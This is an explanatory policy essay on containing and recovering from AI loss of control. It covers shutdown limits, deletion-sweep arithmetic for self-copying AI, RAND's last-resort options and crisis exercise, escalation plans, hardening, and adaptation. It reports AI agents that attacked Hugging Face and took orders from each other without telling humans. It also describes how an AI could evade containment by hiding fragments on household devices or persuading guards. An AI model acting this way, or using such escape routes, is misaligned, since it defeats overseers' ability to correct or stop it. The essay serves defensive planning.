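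An off switch can also work and still leave the problem in place. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* distinguishes stopping a component from stopping the process it is part of. If an AI has placed orders with a hundred suppliers, switching it off does not cancel the orders, and other automated systems may keep acting on them. Shutdown solves the problem only when people notice the danger in time, can trace it to machines they can reach, and can stop those machines without causing greater harm.

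Dependence on AI undermines the last of these conditions. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) warns that if AI is built into power grids, communications and finance, shutting it down could disrupt civilisation. Some people would also try to keep it running. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) compares this to Bitcoin and illegal websites, which governments cannot permanently shut down because many people have a stake in them. An AI that earned money for enough people might be able to keep running without hiding.

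### What an AI needs, and what people need

Containment means cutting an out-of-control system off from the things it needs to operate. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) lists five of them. An AI would need all five to operate worldwide, but some of them might be enough for it to keep operating in one region. Containment is difficult because people need the same five things.

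| What the AI needs | What cutting it would do to the AI | What people would lose |
|---|---|---|
| Data centres | Remove the computers that large models run on | Online services in the same buildings, such as payments and hospital records |
| Networks | Stop copies from spreading and coordinating | Communications, banking, traffic control and the ordering of goods |
| Robots | Limit what it can do physically | Driverless transport and automated warehouse work |
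| Production | Stop it from replacing worn-out chips and machines | Manufactured goods, including medicines and spare parts |
| Power | Stop nearly everything above | Water pumps, refrigeration, heating and life-support equipment |

The list is roughly in order of harm to people, and cutting power would do by far the most. Gruetzemacher expects that a widespread power shutdown would disrupt medical care, food and water for billions of people. But he doesn't quantify any of these harms, so nobody could use the list to decide when a shutdown would be worth the harm.

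People are also at a disadvantage if they try to outlast an AI. A model stored on a disk can remain intact for years without electricity, while a city without power is in serious trouble within days. In the long run, people may have the advantage, because chips wear out and power stations need repairs. As long as only people can do that work, an AI that destroyed its human maintainers would eventually fail too.

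### How quickly the survivors could recover

Suppose 100 copies of an AI are running on computers around the world, and their number doubles every six hours. After two days, or eight doublings, there are 25,600 copies. Responders then find and delete 99% of them in a single operation. The remaining 256 copies grow back to 25,600 in about 40 hours.

A better operation buys surprisingly little extra time. Deleting 99.9% of the copies instead of 99% leaves a tenth as many survivors, but it delays the recovery by only another 20 hours. Responders would therefore have to repeat the operation, and the longer they waited between sweeps, the more thorough each one would have to be:

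| Time between sweeps | Growth between sweeps | Share each sweep must delete to stop the total from rising |
|---|---|---|
| 6 hours | 2 times | 50% |
| 12 hours | 4 times | 75% |
| 24 hours | 16 times | about 94% |
| 48 hours | 256 times | 99.6% |

If daily sweeps deleted 99% of the copies each time, the fifth sweep would probably delete the last copy. If they deleted only 90%, the number of copies would still grow by 60% a day. The AI might also learn how the responders were finding it, and then later sweeps would catch fewer copies.

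These numbers are invented, and nobody has seen a large model copy itself like this. The example assumes that the doubling time stays the same, that each sweep is instantaneous and, most importantly, that there is always spare hardware. The largest models run on groups of specialised chips, most of which are in data centres where their owners are already using them.

Suppose instead that the AI can find room for only 30,000 copies. If the responders delete 25,344 copies but leave the machines unprotected, the survivors recover in 40 hours as before. If they also disconnect those machines, there is room for only 4,656 copies, and the survivors fill it in about 25 hours. A second sweep of the same quality leaves 47 copies and no room for more. The AI could also be limited by how fast it acquires machines. If it could rent only 100 a day with stolen money, replacing what it lost would take more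 than eight months.

Taking away hardware works much better than deleting copies. Barnett and colleagues suggest stricter identity checks at cloud computing companies, online financial services and freelance work websites, which would make it harder for an AI to rent machines or earn money to pay for them. This protection would weaken if dangerous models became small enough to run on ordinary laptops, because there are so many of them and nobody tracks them.

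### Three last resorts

If an AI had already spread around the world and threatened people's survival, governments might consider measures that would otherwise be unthinkable. Vermeer (2025) assesses three such measures in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, written for RAND, an American research organisation. He considers only options with global reach that the United States might carry out alone and at short notice, which excludes local measures such as cutting the power to a data centre.

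**Electromagnetic pulse.** A nuclear weapon that explodes at high altitude produces a pulse that can damage electronics on the ground. At its strongest, the field is 50,000 volts per metre, enough to induce 500 volts in a one-centimetre antenna. But buildings weaken the pulse. Metal siding and a lack of windows reduce it to a tenth of its strength, and large data centres may be especially well shielded. Each explosion also produces a strong field over only about 100,000 square kilometres, so it would take 50 to 100 explosions to cover the mainland United States and about 150 to cover a tenth of the world's land. The explosions would have to be staggered, because the atmosphere takes time to recover after each one.

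The pulse might well do more harm to the power grid than to the computers. People would then lose the electricity and communications they needed to fight whatever was left of the AI. The pulse would also look like a first strike to other nuclear powers, which might retaliate. Vermeer concludes that this may not be a viable option. That seems understated, because the plan could start a nuclear war and still leave the AI running.

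**Shutting down the internet.** Vermeer examines three ways to shut down the internet. The first is to attack the domain name system, the directory that turns a website's name into a numerical address. It depends on 13 root servers run by 12 organisations, nine of them based in the United States. If all the servers went offline, most lookups would fail after about a day, when copies stored elsewhere had expired. This is probably the easiest method, but it would cut off people, who rely on the directory, while an AI could keep its own list of numerical addresses.

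The second method is to attack the system that networks use to share which addresses they can reach. If the largest carriers all withdrew this information at once, nearly the whole internet would become unreachable. But most of these carriers are probably outside the United States, and a capable AI might find routes through smaller networks.

The third method is to disconnect the cables. There are more than 1,500 exchanges where networks meet, and more than 600 existing or planned undersea cables. Disabling the 10 to 20 biggest exchanges and some important groups of cables would probably disrupt most traffic, but private cables and satellite links would remain. Vermeer thinks a complete physical shutdown cannot be completed quickly enough to be useful.

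Any of these methods would badly disrupt banking, public safety and the control of industrial equipment, and responders would have to organise the rest of their campaign without the internet. At best, a shutdown would contain the AI without removing it. Even a partial shutdown could help if it slowed the copying. If the copies in the earlier example doubled once a day instead of every six hours, the AI would need almost a week to recover from the deletion of 99% of them.

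Vermeer describes two kinds of specialised AI system that could be used against a rogue AI. "Digital vermin" would spread from computer to computer and use up processing power, leaving less for the rogue AI. A "hunter/killer" would look for the rogue AI and delete it. Both would have to break into computers, and digital vermin would also have to modify themselves as they spread, so people might lose control of these systems as well. A built-in off switch would reduce this danger, but the rogue AI might find the switch and use it.

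A hunter/killer AI might need as much independence as the rogue AI to compete with it, and the restrictions that kept it under human control might make it lose. But its operators could give it whole data centres, while the rogue AI would have to rely on stolen machines. Vermeer considers AI tools more likely to work than the other two options, but highly speculative.

He concludes that existing tools are unlikely to stop an AI that has spread worldwide, and that this makes prevention and advance planning with other countries more important. Joint planning matters even more because no government can count on destroying the machines in another country. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* points out that neither of the two leading AI powers could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. But Vermeer chose an extreme case, so we can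 infer little from his conclusion about an AI that people discover while it is still in one or two data centres.

### Rehearsing the crisis

A government would also have to recognise what it was dealing with. RAND tested this in an exercise called Robot Insurgency, described in *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux et al., 2025). RAND ran four two-hour sessions from the spring of 2025, each with different people. The 50 participants played the president's most senior security advisers. Seventeen were current or former US officials, and the others were analysts from RAND and elsewhere.

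In the first half, a cyberattack has struck driverless cars, drones, robots, and water and power systems across the United States. Twenty-six people are dead in Los Angeles, other countries report similar attacks, and nobody knows who is responsible. In the second half, set a week later, investigators have traced the attack to AI agents that nobody controls. The agents are spreading through the world's computers and taking over factories, and their motives are unknown.

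The players' advice in the first half depended mostly on whom they blamed. If China had done it, they considered it an act of war and wanted to prevent a Chinese move elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. If a rogue AI had done it, they wanted China's help in locking down networks immediately. The United States could hardly do both, so players looked for steps that would make sense whoever was responsible, such as isolating suspect data centres and strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure.

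The players also found that they lacked the means to do much of what they wanted. In every session they tried to shut down the infected machines, but they doubted that the government could do so. The government did not know which systems were most vulnerable, and private companies owned most of what it would have to switch off. Some players suggested physical switches, since an AI that had taken over a machine might also control any software switch on it. Players in one session realised they could not trust the telephone network either. Many thought an effective response might be nearly impossible once the AI had spread so far.

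The players also disagreed about whether to enlist the public. Some wanted to ask citizens to destroy dangerous machines as a form of civil defence. Others feared that crowds would smash equipment the country needed for its recovery.

The exercise is not evidence of how likely such an attack is, because its designers decided in advance that the AI would escape and spread. Four short sessions also cannot establish how a real government would behave. But Smith and colleagues wanted to learn what officials would wish they had prepared, and an exercise is a reasonable way to find out. The players asked for a plan written before the crisis, backup systems for essential services, and a private channel to China for discussing rogue AI.

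### Circuit-breakers and escalation

Gruetzemacher outlines such a plan. He separates the two cases in the safety report's definition of loss of control. If recovery is impossible, no emergency plan will help, and the only useful work is what people do beforehand to keep recovery possible. If recovery is extremely costly, the right response depends on whether anything is working against the recovery.

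Some losses of control would be accidents. For example, many AI systems might react to each other faster than people can follow and together use up a region's electricity. For these cases, Gruetzemacher recommends circuit-breakers similar to those used in stock exchanges, power grids and nuclear reactors. They would cut connections when activity passed a set limit, and people could reset them after investigating. If a circuit-breaker fails, the system should disconnect by default.

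This is sensible for fast accidents, but Gruetzemacher also counts gradual dependence as accidental, and a circuit-breaker works badly for that. Dependence that builds up over ten years may never pass a limit on any particular day. If something did trip the breaker, the older way of working might no longer be available, as at the benefits agency whose caseworkers had left.

If an AI is deliberately resisting, he proposes escalating through increasingly severe steps, an approach that borrows from planning for nuclear crises. Responders would begin by watching the AI more closely and isolating individual systems, up to a single data centre. They would then shut down groups of data centres and parts of the network, in coordination with other countries. At the highest level, governments would shut down power and production on a large scale, accepting catastrophic harm to prevent something even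 worse. Each level would need approval from more senior people, and each measure would stay in force until they had verified that the threat was gone.

Gruetzemacher suggests taking a severe step once the incident has done about as much damage as the step itself would. That rule works poorly for anything that grows exponentially. In the copying example, the number of copies rises 256-fold in two days. A government that waited until the AI had done as much harm as a power cut would suffer that harm and still have to impose the power cut. It would do better to compare the harm of acting now with the harm it expects from waiting, although that requires forecasting in the middle of a crisis.

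The plan's most useful point is that containment alone doesn't end the emergency. If people reconnect the network while the AI still exists somewhere, the emergency starts again. Gruetzemacher imagines an AI that hides pieces of itself on many household devices, along with a small program that monitors the news and reassembles the pieces when governments are reported to be relaxing their emergency measures. He therefore wants responders to neutralise the threat before they lift containment. In the Hugging Face incident, leftover keys let agents back into OpenAI's network.

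Neutralising such an AI could be very slow, because it is hard to prove that no copy is left. The surest method is to replace the computers and network equipment, or never reconnect them. Gruetzemacher doubts that anyone would choose this unless the damage was already close to threatening human survival. Meanwhile, people would have to live without whatever the government had shut off, and the pressure to declare the AI neutralised too early would be immense.

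His plan leaves out how to detect an incident and confirm what it is. This is a serious gap because responders must know whether they face an accident or an adversary before choosing between a circuit-breaker and escalation. RAND's players had trouble with this kind of question.

### Can physical limits hold?

All these plans assume that people keep some advantage over the AI, which may seem hopeless against a far more intelligent system. *Option control* discusses the hypothesis that only another superintelligent agent could stop a superintelligent one from gaining a decisive advantage. If so, Vermeer's hunter/killer would be the only defence left, and people would have to trust it completely.

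Vermeer and Heitzenrater, in *Can Humans Devise Practical Safeguards That Are Reliable*, propose that defenders can rely on limits that no amount of intelligence removes. For example, a signal cannot get through sufficiently thick shielding, and some calculations would take longer than the age of the universe. They imagine two people, Alice and Bob, exchanging a secret message while an AI tries to read it. As the AI becomes more capable, Alice and Bob take their keys offline, shield their equipment and adopt stronger encryption. Finally they use a one-time pad, a list of truly random numbers as long as the message, which they use once and then destroy. Without the pad, the coded message reveals nothing about its content except perhaps the length, however capable the AI is.

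Most encryption depends on the unproven belief that certain mathematical problems are hard, and a more capable AI might find a shortcut. The one-time pad doesn't depend on that belief, but it protects only the secrecy of a message, and only while nobody steals the pad or persuades someone who has it to hand it over.

*Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try* makes this objection more broadly. Stuxnet, a malicious program written by people, got into computers that weren't connected to the internet. Shielding and encryption fail if someone on the inside cooperates. The article also describes an experiment in which Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of MIRI, played an AI trying to persuade a human gatekeeper to release it. He often won.

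Vermeer and Heitzenrater reply that no defence has to be perfect. Persuasion is an unreliable way to gain access, and every attempt risks exposing the AI. Suppose three guards must all agree before anyone can open a system, and the AI has a 10% chance of persuading each of them. If the guards decide independently, each attempt has a 0.1% chance of success. Over 1,000 attempts, the AI would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. But if each failed attempt has a 5% chance of raising the alarm, and an alarm ends the attempts, the AI's chance of ever getting in falls to about 2%.

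This is the best argument for hardening, but it depends on the fragile assumptions that the guards decide independently and that an alarm makes people act. A single forged order from their superior could convince all three guards. The incidents of 2026 give reason to doubt that people would act on an alarm, and a very capable AI would presumably choose an approach less likely to raise one.

Gruetzemacher wants to apply the same idea to infrastructure. Robots would have hardware that stopped them from working unless they regularly received a coded permission from equipment that people control. Large power stations would have a physical shutdown that no hacker could bypass, and two people would have to be present to restart them. He argues that enough measures like these would make an otherwise impossible recovery possible, though extremely costly. He adds that making success less certain might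 deter an AI planning a takeover. That could work on an AI that is able to wait, but Gruetzemacher acknowledges that one that expected to be replaced soon might take the risk anyway.

Such switches could be dangerous. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* asks how to secure an off switch against human hackers, and against a misaligned AI that might use it to shut down other AI systems. If a country's robots all stop when they lose permission to run, its enemies could disable them by attacking the one centre that grants permission. Dividing that authority among several independent centres would reduce this risk, but would make it harder to stop everything at once.

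The scale of the work is another obstacle. *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try* says that an attacker could also use weapons, water supplies, nuclear plants and self-driving cars, and that people probably could not surround all of these with human guards. Upgrades could take years, which might be too long if AI improved quickly, and they would not help against an AI that invented a weapon nobody had thought of. That AI would still face physical limits, but people cannot use those limits to design defences until they know what they are defending against.

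According to the same article, hardening has one major advantage over alignment, because aligning one company's model does nothing about a model that someone else builds carelessly or uses to attack people. A power station that resists attack is protected against all of these models and against ordinary hackers. Governments can therefore pay for some of this work before settling the argument about superintelligence, though protection that stops a human attacker may not stop a far more capable AI.

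## Adapting to advanced AI

Strengthening a power station before anyone attacks it is a form of adaptation. It reduces the harm AI can do without changing AI's capabilities. Most work on adaptation concerns misuse, where people use AI to cause harm. It is less clear how well the same methods would work against loss of control.

### From capability to harm

Bernardi and colleagues trace harm from AI along a chain of five events: development, diffusion, use, initial harm and impact. Their example is spear phishing, in which criminals write emails tailored to particular people to trick them into giving away access. A company develops a model that writes persuasive emails, and the model spreads until criminals have it. One criminal uses it to email the staff of an arms manufacturer. The initial harm comes when an employee is tricked and the criminal gets into the firm's files. The impact comes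 later, if the criminal sells the files to a foreign government that copies a weapon or learns how to defeat it.

Restraint acts on development and diffusion, while adaptation acts on the rest of the chain. Blocking makes the use harder or less attractive. The manufacturer can hide its employees' contact details, and governments can punish phishing often enough to deter it. Defence stops the email from succeeding. The manufacturer can train its staff to recognise phishing emails, and let only a few people open sensitive files, and only with a colleague's approval. Remedy limits the damage once the criminal is in. The manufacturer could keep misleading documents among the real ones, so the buyer cannot rely on what he has bought. None of these measures depends on which model wrote the email, or on whether a model wrote it at all.

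Punishing a crime counts as blocking because it is meant to deter later ones. Punishment mostly doesn't work against active loss of control. Bernardi and colleagues note that an AI system outside human control may not have a user, and the threat of prison does not deter a program. People can still block the system by denying it the accounts, money and computers it would need.

### Why restraint leaves gaps

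The first argument for adaptation is that AI gets cheaper to build. The computing power to train OpenAI's GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in 2020, and two years later the company Mosaic offered the same performance for a tenth of that. By 2024, 29 organisations had trained 56 models with more computing power than GPT-3. A rule that applies above a fixed level of capability therefore covers more developers every year. It might one day cover private citizens, and Bernardi and colleagues consider regulating them impractical and undesirable. A rule for only the most advanced models of the day is easier to enforce, but it lets dangerous capabilities spread once more advanced models appear.

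Safeguards also fail. Some developers release models without them, and small teams can cheaply strip them from any model whose weights (the numbers it learned in training) they can download. Weights can also leak online, as those of Meta's Llama model did a week after the company began offering them to researchers on request.

Even a restriction that works stops good uses along with bad ones. A model with no knowledge of virology is less useful to a terrorist, but also to a student or a scientist trying to cure a disease. Adaptation can be more selective. A laboratory supplier that checks who is ordering dangerous materials can turn the terrorist away and still serve the scientist.

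Older technologies give some reason for optimism, but adapting to them was slow. *Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI*, an essay by a co-author of the 2024 paper, describes how road deaths began to fall around 1970 even as the number of vehicles kept growing. By then people had been driving for more than half a century. Speed limits and changing attitudes to drink-driving helped, but so did seat belts, airbags and crumple zones. Those are changes to the car itself, so adaptation was not the only cause.

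Adapting is a cycle in which a society identifies and assesses a risk, finds and compares possible responses, carries out the best ones, and measures whether they helped. Each step can stall. Bernardi and colleagues point out that societies took decades to act against smoking after its dangers were widely understood. The link between cause and harm is often much less direct with AI than with cigarettes.

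### Handing decisions to AI

Bernardi and colleagues also apply the chain to what amounts to passive loss of control. Here, the use is institutions' growing reliance on AI to make decisions. As the AI's work becomes harder for people to check, institutions bring in AI auditors and rely on AI even more. The initial harm is that AI makes high-stakes decisions on a large scale and nobody can oversee them effectively. The impact ranges from biased court decisions to military escalation and, if the systems are misaligned, to existential catastrophe.

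They offer their remedies only to illustrate the method and do not vouch for any of them. The invented benefits agency, whose AI system decides 100,000 claims a day, is a convenient example to test them on.

For blocking, they suggest limiting automation in some industries and government roles until the systems have proved trustworthy, as regulators require trials of new drugs. A trial in working hospitals could have exposed the weakness of Epic's sepsis tool before doctors relied on it. But AI developers, unlike drug makers, keep updating their products after approval, and any update might need another trial. A trial also tests only the system, and the benefits agency lost control because its caseworkers left, even though the AI's error rate never changed. A better condition for approval would require the agency to show every year that it can still handle urgent claims without the system.

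Several of the proposed measures are forms of defence. The simplest is to require human approval of certain decisions, as a 2023 US bill would have done for launching nuclear weapons. This suits rare and extremely serious decisions, but not those of the benefits agency, where each reviewer can properly check 50 a day and checking them all would take 2,000 reviewers.

Another defence is to audit the AI's provisional decisions before anyone acts on them, and to attack the audit deliberately to find its weaknesses. This is promising because a deliberate test can quickly show whether the audit has got worse. The agency used a second AI system to flag suspicious decisions, but reviewers needed months to tell whether that system had got worse because they rarely found an error it had missed. Suppose the agency plants 100 wrong decisions a day among the real ones. A system that finds 60% of errors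 will flag about 60 of them, and one that now finds only 20% will flag about 20, so the decline is obvious within a day. However, the planted errors must resemble the real ones, and the test would fail against an AI that could recognise them and tried to appear reliable.

Protecting whistleblowers works only while people inside an organisation know enough to see that something is wrong. Replacing an employee with an AI agent removes a potential whistleblower, and the agent may not take over that role. None of the agents that joined the attack on Hugging Face told a human about it.

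The paper also lists research on making AI act as people wish even when they cannot supervise it. This research could help more than anything else on the list, but it changes the AI itself, so it fits poorly with the paper's definition of adaptation.

As a remedy, government agencies could remove harmful AI decision-makers from critical roles, much as competition authorities intervene against companies that harm consumers. The benefits agency's director always had the legal power to turn the system off, but did not have the 4,000 caseworkers needed to replace it. This remedy therefore depends on staff who were hired and trained years earlier. Sharing incident reports costs less and could reveal that forty agencies using the same model were all refusing the same kind of valid claim, although the reports can include only errors that someone noticed.

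### Adaptation buffers

A society has some time to prepare for misuse, because a dangerous capability does not reach everyone at once. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former member of OpenAI's board, describes how to use that time. She starts by distinguishing two targets for policy. A frontier target is the most advanced models at any given time, which only a few companies can afford to build. A fixed-capability target is a particular ability, such as helping a novice hack the power grid.

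Keeping a given AI capability from spreading gets harder every year, because the cost of matching it falls quickly after the first developer achieves it. Toner compares this to a world in which building a nuclear bomb takes less and less uranium as technology advances. Inspectors could at first watch only enrichment plants, but would eventually have to watch anyone with enough land, since ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. She concludes that trying to contain a dangerous AI capability indefinitely would be both invasive and ineffective.

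But a temporary delay is useful. She calls the time between a clear forecast of a dangerous capability and its wide availability an adaptation buffer. Delaying open release or foreseeing the danger sooner can lengthen it. During the buffer, governments and companies could screen orders for synthetic DNA, stockpile protective equipment, plan how to recover from a large attack and help essential services rework their security.

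How long is the buffer now? Open-weight models, which anyone can download, give a rough answer. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how long before each release a commercially available model had reached the same score on a general index:

| Open-weight model | Days behind at release |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 71 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 130 |
| Kimi K3 | 95 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64 |
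| Amazon Ergo | 175 |

On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, matched a score that a closed model had reached 93 days earlier. The lag seems to be longer for hacking. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* compares models on cybersecurity alone. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that the best open-weight model in October scored 160, two closed models from April scored 162 and 165, and the leading closed models scored 171. They warn that some scores come from only a few tests. The comparison was also published before Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights were released.

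These figures cover only the last part of the buffer. A company may have had the capability privately for some time before selling it, as Raschka notes, and a good forecast could have come even earlier. A model that anyone can download may also need expensive hardware to run. But a defender who starts preparing only once a capability is on sale has just two to six months or so, and perhaps slightly longer for hacking.

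### Giving defenders the better tools

Defenders can do more with a short buffer if they get the most capable models first. Bernardi and colleagues recommend that governments reward AI companies for giving defenders early access, so that they can find and fix software flaws before attackers with older models exploit them. They cite Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, who argued in 2023 for speeding up technologies that favour defence over attack. Buterin's proposal covers much more than AI, including protection against disease and more secure software. It appeals to people who distrust both unrestricted development and strong central control, because they can act on it by building particular technologies, without needing a world authority to stop others from building theirs.

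Adapting to advanced AI is difficult because many technologies help attackers as well as defenders. A program that finds flaws in software benefits whoever runs it first. Defenders also have to repair the flaws they find, which may mean updating a hospital machine that has to keep running. Each hospital remains exposed until somebody installs the repair, and an attacker needs only one that hasn't done so.

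### The dispute over resilience

Narayanan and Kapoor, who see AI as a normal technology, want governments to rely mainly on resilience. The journalist Derek Thompson agreed with them that AI would change the labour market slowly but disagreed about its dangers. By their account, he argued that AI is abnormal because it develops dangerous abilities that its makers do not foresee, and that this justifies extraordinary rules against selling some products.

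In a reply on the Knight First Amendment Institute's website, Kapoor and Narayanan call a rule extraordinary if it restricts people because of a harm that has not yet happened, burdens companies that are not the wrongdoers, or bypasses ordinary lawmaking. They accept that such rules are sometimes right, but the more of these features a rule has, the stronger the justification they want for it.

Supporters of adaptation draw much of their evidence from computer security. When the first worms spread across the internet, 15-year-olds could bring down leading websites. Society responded by paying people to report flaws, improving browsers and repairing software faster, rather than by restricting access to computers. Automated tools that anyone could download have long been able to find flaws on a scale no human could match, but they ended up helping defenders more than attackers, partly because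 defenders have deeper access to their own systems. The US government tried to restrict encryption software and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who released some. It later gave up most of these restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking.

This history is good evidence that free access to a powerful tool need not favour attackers. But the older tools did not choose their own targets or try to get around their operators. People could also recover from the harms, since a website that went down was usually back within a week.

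Kapoor and Narayanan add that export controls and similar limits delay the spread of capabilities by at most a few months, so governments should urgently invest in resilience. But such a short delay also limits how much resilience can be built in time. If a hospital needs two years to replace its old software and attackers need six months to get a new model, the hospital is exposed for a year and a half under either policy. Resilience still helps after the capability has spread, whereas a failed restriction leaves a society no better prepared. This is the stronger part of their case, provided that the society can survive until its defenses are ready.

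They argue that governments have done so little to build resilience because it requires legislatures, agencies and thousands of local organisations to cooperate, while a president can restrict a company alone. They describe the US federal government as hobbled by veto points and procedure, and are not surprised by its poor record on resilience. By their own account, then, the United States has to rebuild its ability to organise this cooperation before it can carry out their preferred strategy.

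### What has been funded

Some of the work has started. Two US research agencies, DARPA for defence and ARPA-H for health, funded work on protecting infrastructure before AI tools for finding software flaws became widespread. Anthropic's Project Glasswing gives selected organisations AI tools to find flaws in important software. Kapoor and Narayanan call this project and OpenAI's cybersecurity grants important but insufficient. The federal action they cite is a letter in which members of Congress urged better coordination.

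OpenAI made the largest of these commitments seven weeks after Hugging Face disclosed the attack. Its announcement of 3 September 2026, *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders*, promises $1 billion in subsidised access to its cybersecurity products, training, technical support and partnerships. The Straits Times' *OpenAI commits US$1 billion to cyberdefence effort amid AI safety scrutiny* (2026) reports that operators of essential services in the United States come first. Part of the sum is a discount on OpenAI's own products, so hospitals could not spend all of it as they liked. The OpenAI Foundation, the company's non-profit arm, has also made "AI Resilience" one of its first three priorities.

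These cybersecurity programmes would help against both criminals and an AI that breaks into networks, but they do little about passive loss of control. Subsidised software does not help a benefits agency rehire the caseworkers it has dismissed, and a hospital that relies on an AI company for its security has one more system that it cannot easily stop using.

### When one success is enough

A simple calculation shows both the strength and the weakness of adaptation. Suppose criminals use AI to attempt 100 attacks a year, and each successful attack causes $10 million in losses. Blocking stops half of the attempts, defence defeats 90% of the rest, and remedy halves the loss from each attack that succeeds.

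| Measures in place | Attempts | Successes | Loss per success | Yearly harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 100 | $10 million | $1,000 million |
| Blocking | 50 | 50 | $10 million | $500 million |
| Blocking and defence | 50 | 5 | $10 million | $50 million |
| All three | 50 | 5 | $5 million | $25 million |

Three imperfect measures have removed 97.5% of the harm. Halving the number of attempts, the success rate or the loss per success would each halve the total loss, so defenders can work on whichever is cheapest to reduce. A society could tolerate losing $25 million a year and use each of the five successful attempts to learn where its defences are weak.

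If a single success would cause irrecoverable harm, remedy contributes nothing. Each of the 50 remaining attempts still has a 10% chance of success, so the chance that all of them fail is 0.9^50, or about 0.5%, and the harm is about 99.5% likely within the year. A defence that stops 99.9% of attempts lowers this to about 5%, but if attempts continue at the same rate for ten years, the risk over that period rises to about 39%. To keep the risk at 1% a year, the defence would have to stop 99.98% of attempts.

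No single defence is likely to be that good, so people would have to combine several. As with the three guards whom an AI had to persuade, this works only if the defences fail independently. Three defences that each stop 90% of attempts would then stop 99.9% together. But if all three rely on the same AI model and miss the same attacks, together they still stop only 90%, and the yearly risk is back to 99.5%.

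The numbers are invented, and they leave out that an intelligent attacker can learn from its failures. But together with the cycle, they show what adaptation needs. People need warning of the danger to start adapting, and enough time to finish. The defenders must be independent of each other and of the thing they defend against. The harm must be recoverable, because in the cycle people improve defences by learning from failures.

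### Warning

Passive loss of control gives many small signs, such as falling staff numbers and a growing share of decisions that nobody reads, but no clear warning. Companies could report how customers use their systems, as Bernardi and colleagues suggest, but it would be more useful to know how long each institution would take to get its work running again without AI. An institution could measure that time with a drill, and an increase would be a warning long before anything went wrong.

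Warning of active loss of control depends more on tests, but testing is getting harder. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the capabilities that matter for speeding up AI research are also becoming harder to measure. Even evaluators with access to private data can be unsure whether a model has already passed a warning level. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that its models of 15 July posed little risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. METR published this judgement 113 days later. By comparison, the best open-weight model was 93 days behind the frontier in December.

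### Time

Whether adaptation can keep up depends on how quickly institutions respond and how quickly developers improve AI. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) suggests that developers are getting faster. According to Lorica's (2026) summary in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives the earlier period as March 2024 to October 2025. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI, and found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

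The estimate is uncertain, ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and it falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative, so outsiders cannot check much of the reasoning. But the central estimate, if correct, would matter a great deal to defenders. If hospitals need 18 months to find their weaknesses, choose repairs and install them, then at double speed the most advanced models will have improved in that time as much as they used to in three years.

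In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) estimates how much the contribution of research labour must grow to double the pace of AI progress. Cotra works at METR but was not part of this assessment. Progress comes from more computing power and better methods. If only the methods improve faster, they must improve perhaps two to three times as fast to double the overall pace. Finding better methods takes both experiments and labour. If the two matter equally, the contribution of labour must grow by the square of that, or four to nine times. Cotra raises this to about ten because the easiest ideas have already been found. Anthropic's staff have informally estimated their own speed-up at about twelve times.

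These steps rest on a very simple model, and she calls the result very uncertain, but it helps show the imbalance. If AI lets researchers at one company do ten days' work in a day, hospital managers and legislators will speed up far less, because much of their work depends on waiting for budgets, votes and other people's agreement. Cotra and Mowshowitz both discuss a naive extrapolation in which the acceleration compounds and AI reaches superintelligence, or fully automates its own improvement, within about a year. One uncertain doubling is weak evidence for that forecast. But adaptation would struggle well before AI reached either point if each round of defences were out of date by the time it was ready.

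Faster progress at the leading companies might even lengthen the buffer against misuse, if developers of open models could not keep up. There is little sign of this so far, since Kimi K3.1 Pro had the shortest lag of the five releases in the table.

Active loss of control may leave no buffer. The buffer exists because a capability takes time to spread from its developer to people who would misuse it, but an AI that resists correction can be dangerous before it spreads. About 95% of the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on a model OpenAI had not released. Toner says her argument does not cover loss of control, and she is much less hopeful that adaptation would work there. Passive loss of control leaves more time, because organisations take years to rearrange their work around a new technology. But they may become more dependent on it during those years.

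### Independent defenders

Dependence on AI can weaken the people who are supposed to correct its errors. A regulator that uses AI to write its rules and an auditor that uses AI to check the accounts may share the blind spots of the company they oversee, particularly if all three use the same model. Institutions can counter this by buying from different suppliers, paying some people to keep doing the work by hand, and planting errors to test their auditors. These measures are expensive, and competition discourages them because a rival that skips them will have lower costs.

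Active loss of control may reverse the usual advantage of defensive AI. Defenders can use this year's model to beat a criminal who has last year's. But if the most advanced system is the one that has escaped, they have only weaker models to use against it, or copies of the same model that may share its aims. The agents at OpenAI took instructions from one another with hardly any hesitation, so a copy might not be a reliable guard.

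Outsiders responded well to the incidents of 2026. Hugging Face detected the intrusion and locked out the agents a week before OpenAI connected its own tests with the attack, and a student in Texas warned the maintainer of the software project targeted by Mythos 5. Neither belonged to the organisation running the agents, so neither had a reason to keep its tests going. But those agents were clumsy in places and left traces that a person could follow, and a more capable system might leave fewer.

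### Recoverable harm

At first, most of the harm from depending on AI can be undone. An agency can pay a claimant it wrongly refused, and a government can rehire caseworkers if it accepts the cost. This changes if the legislature, the courts and the police also come to depend on AI, because no institution is then left to order the correction. Adaptation therefore suits passive loss of control fairly well if it starts early, but people may not notice when it has become too late to start.

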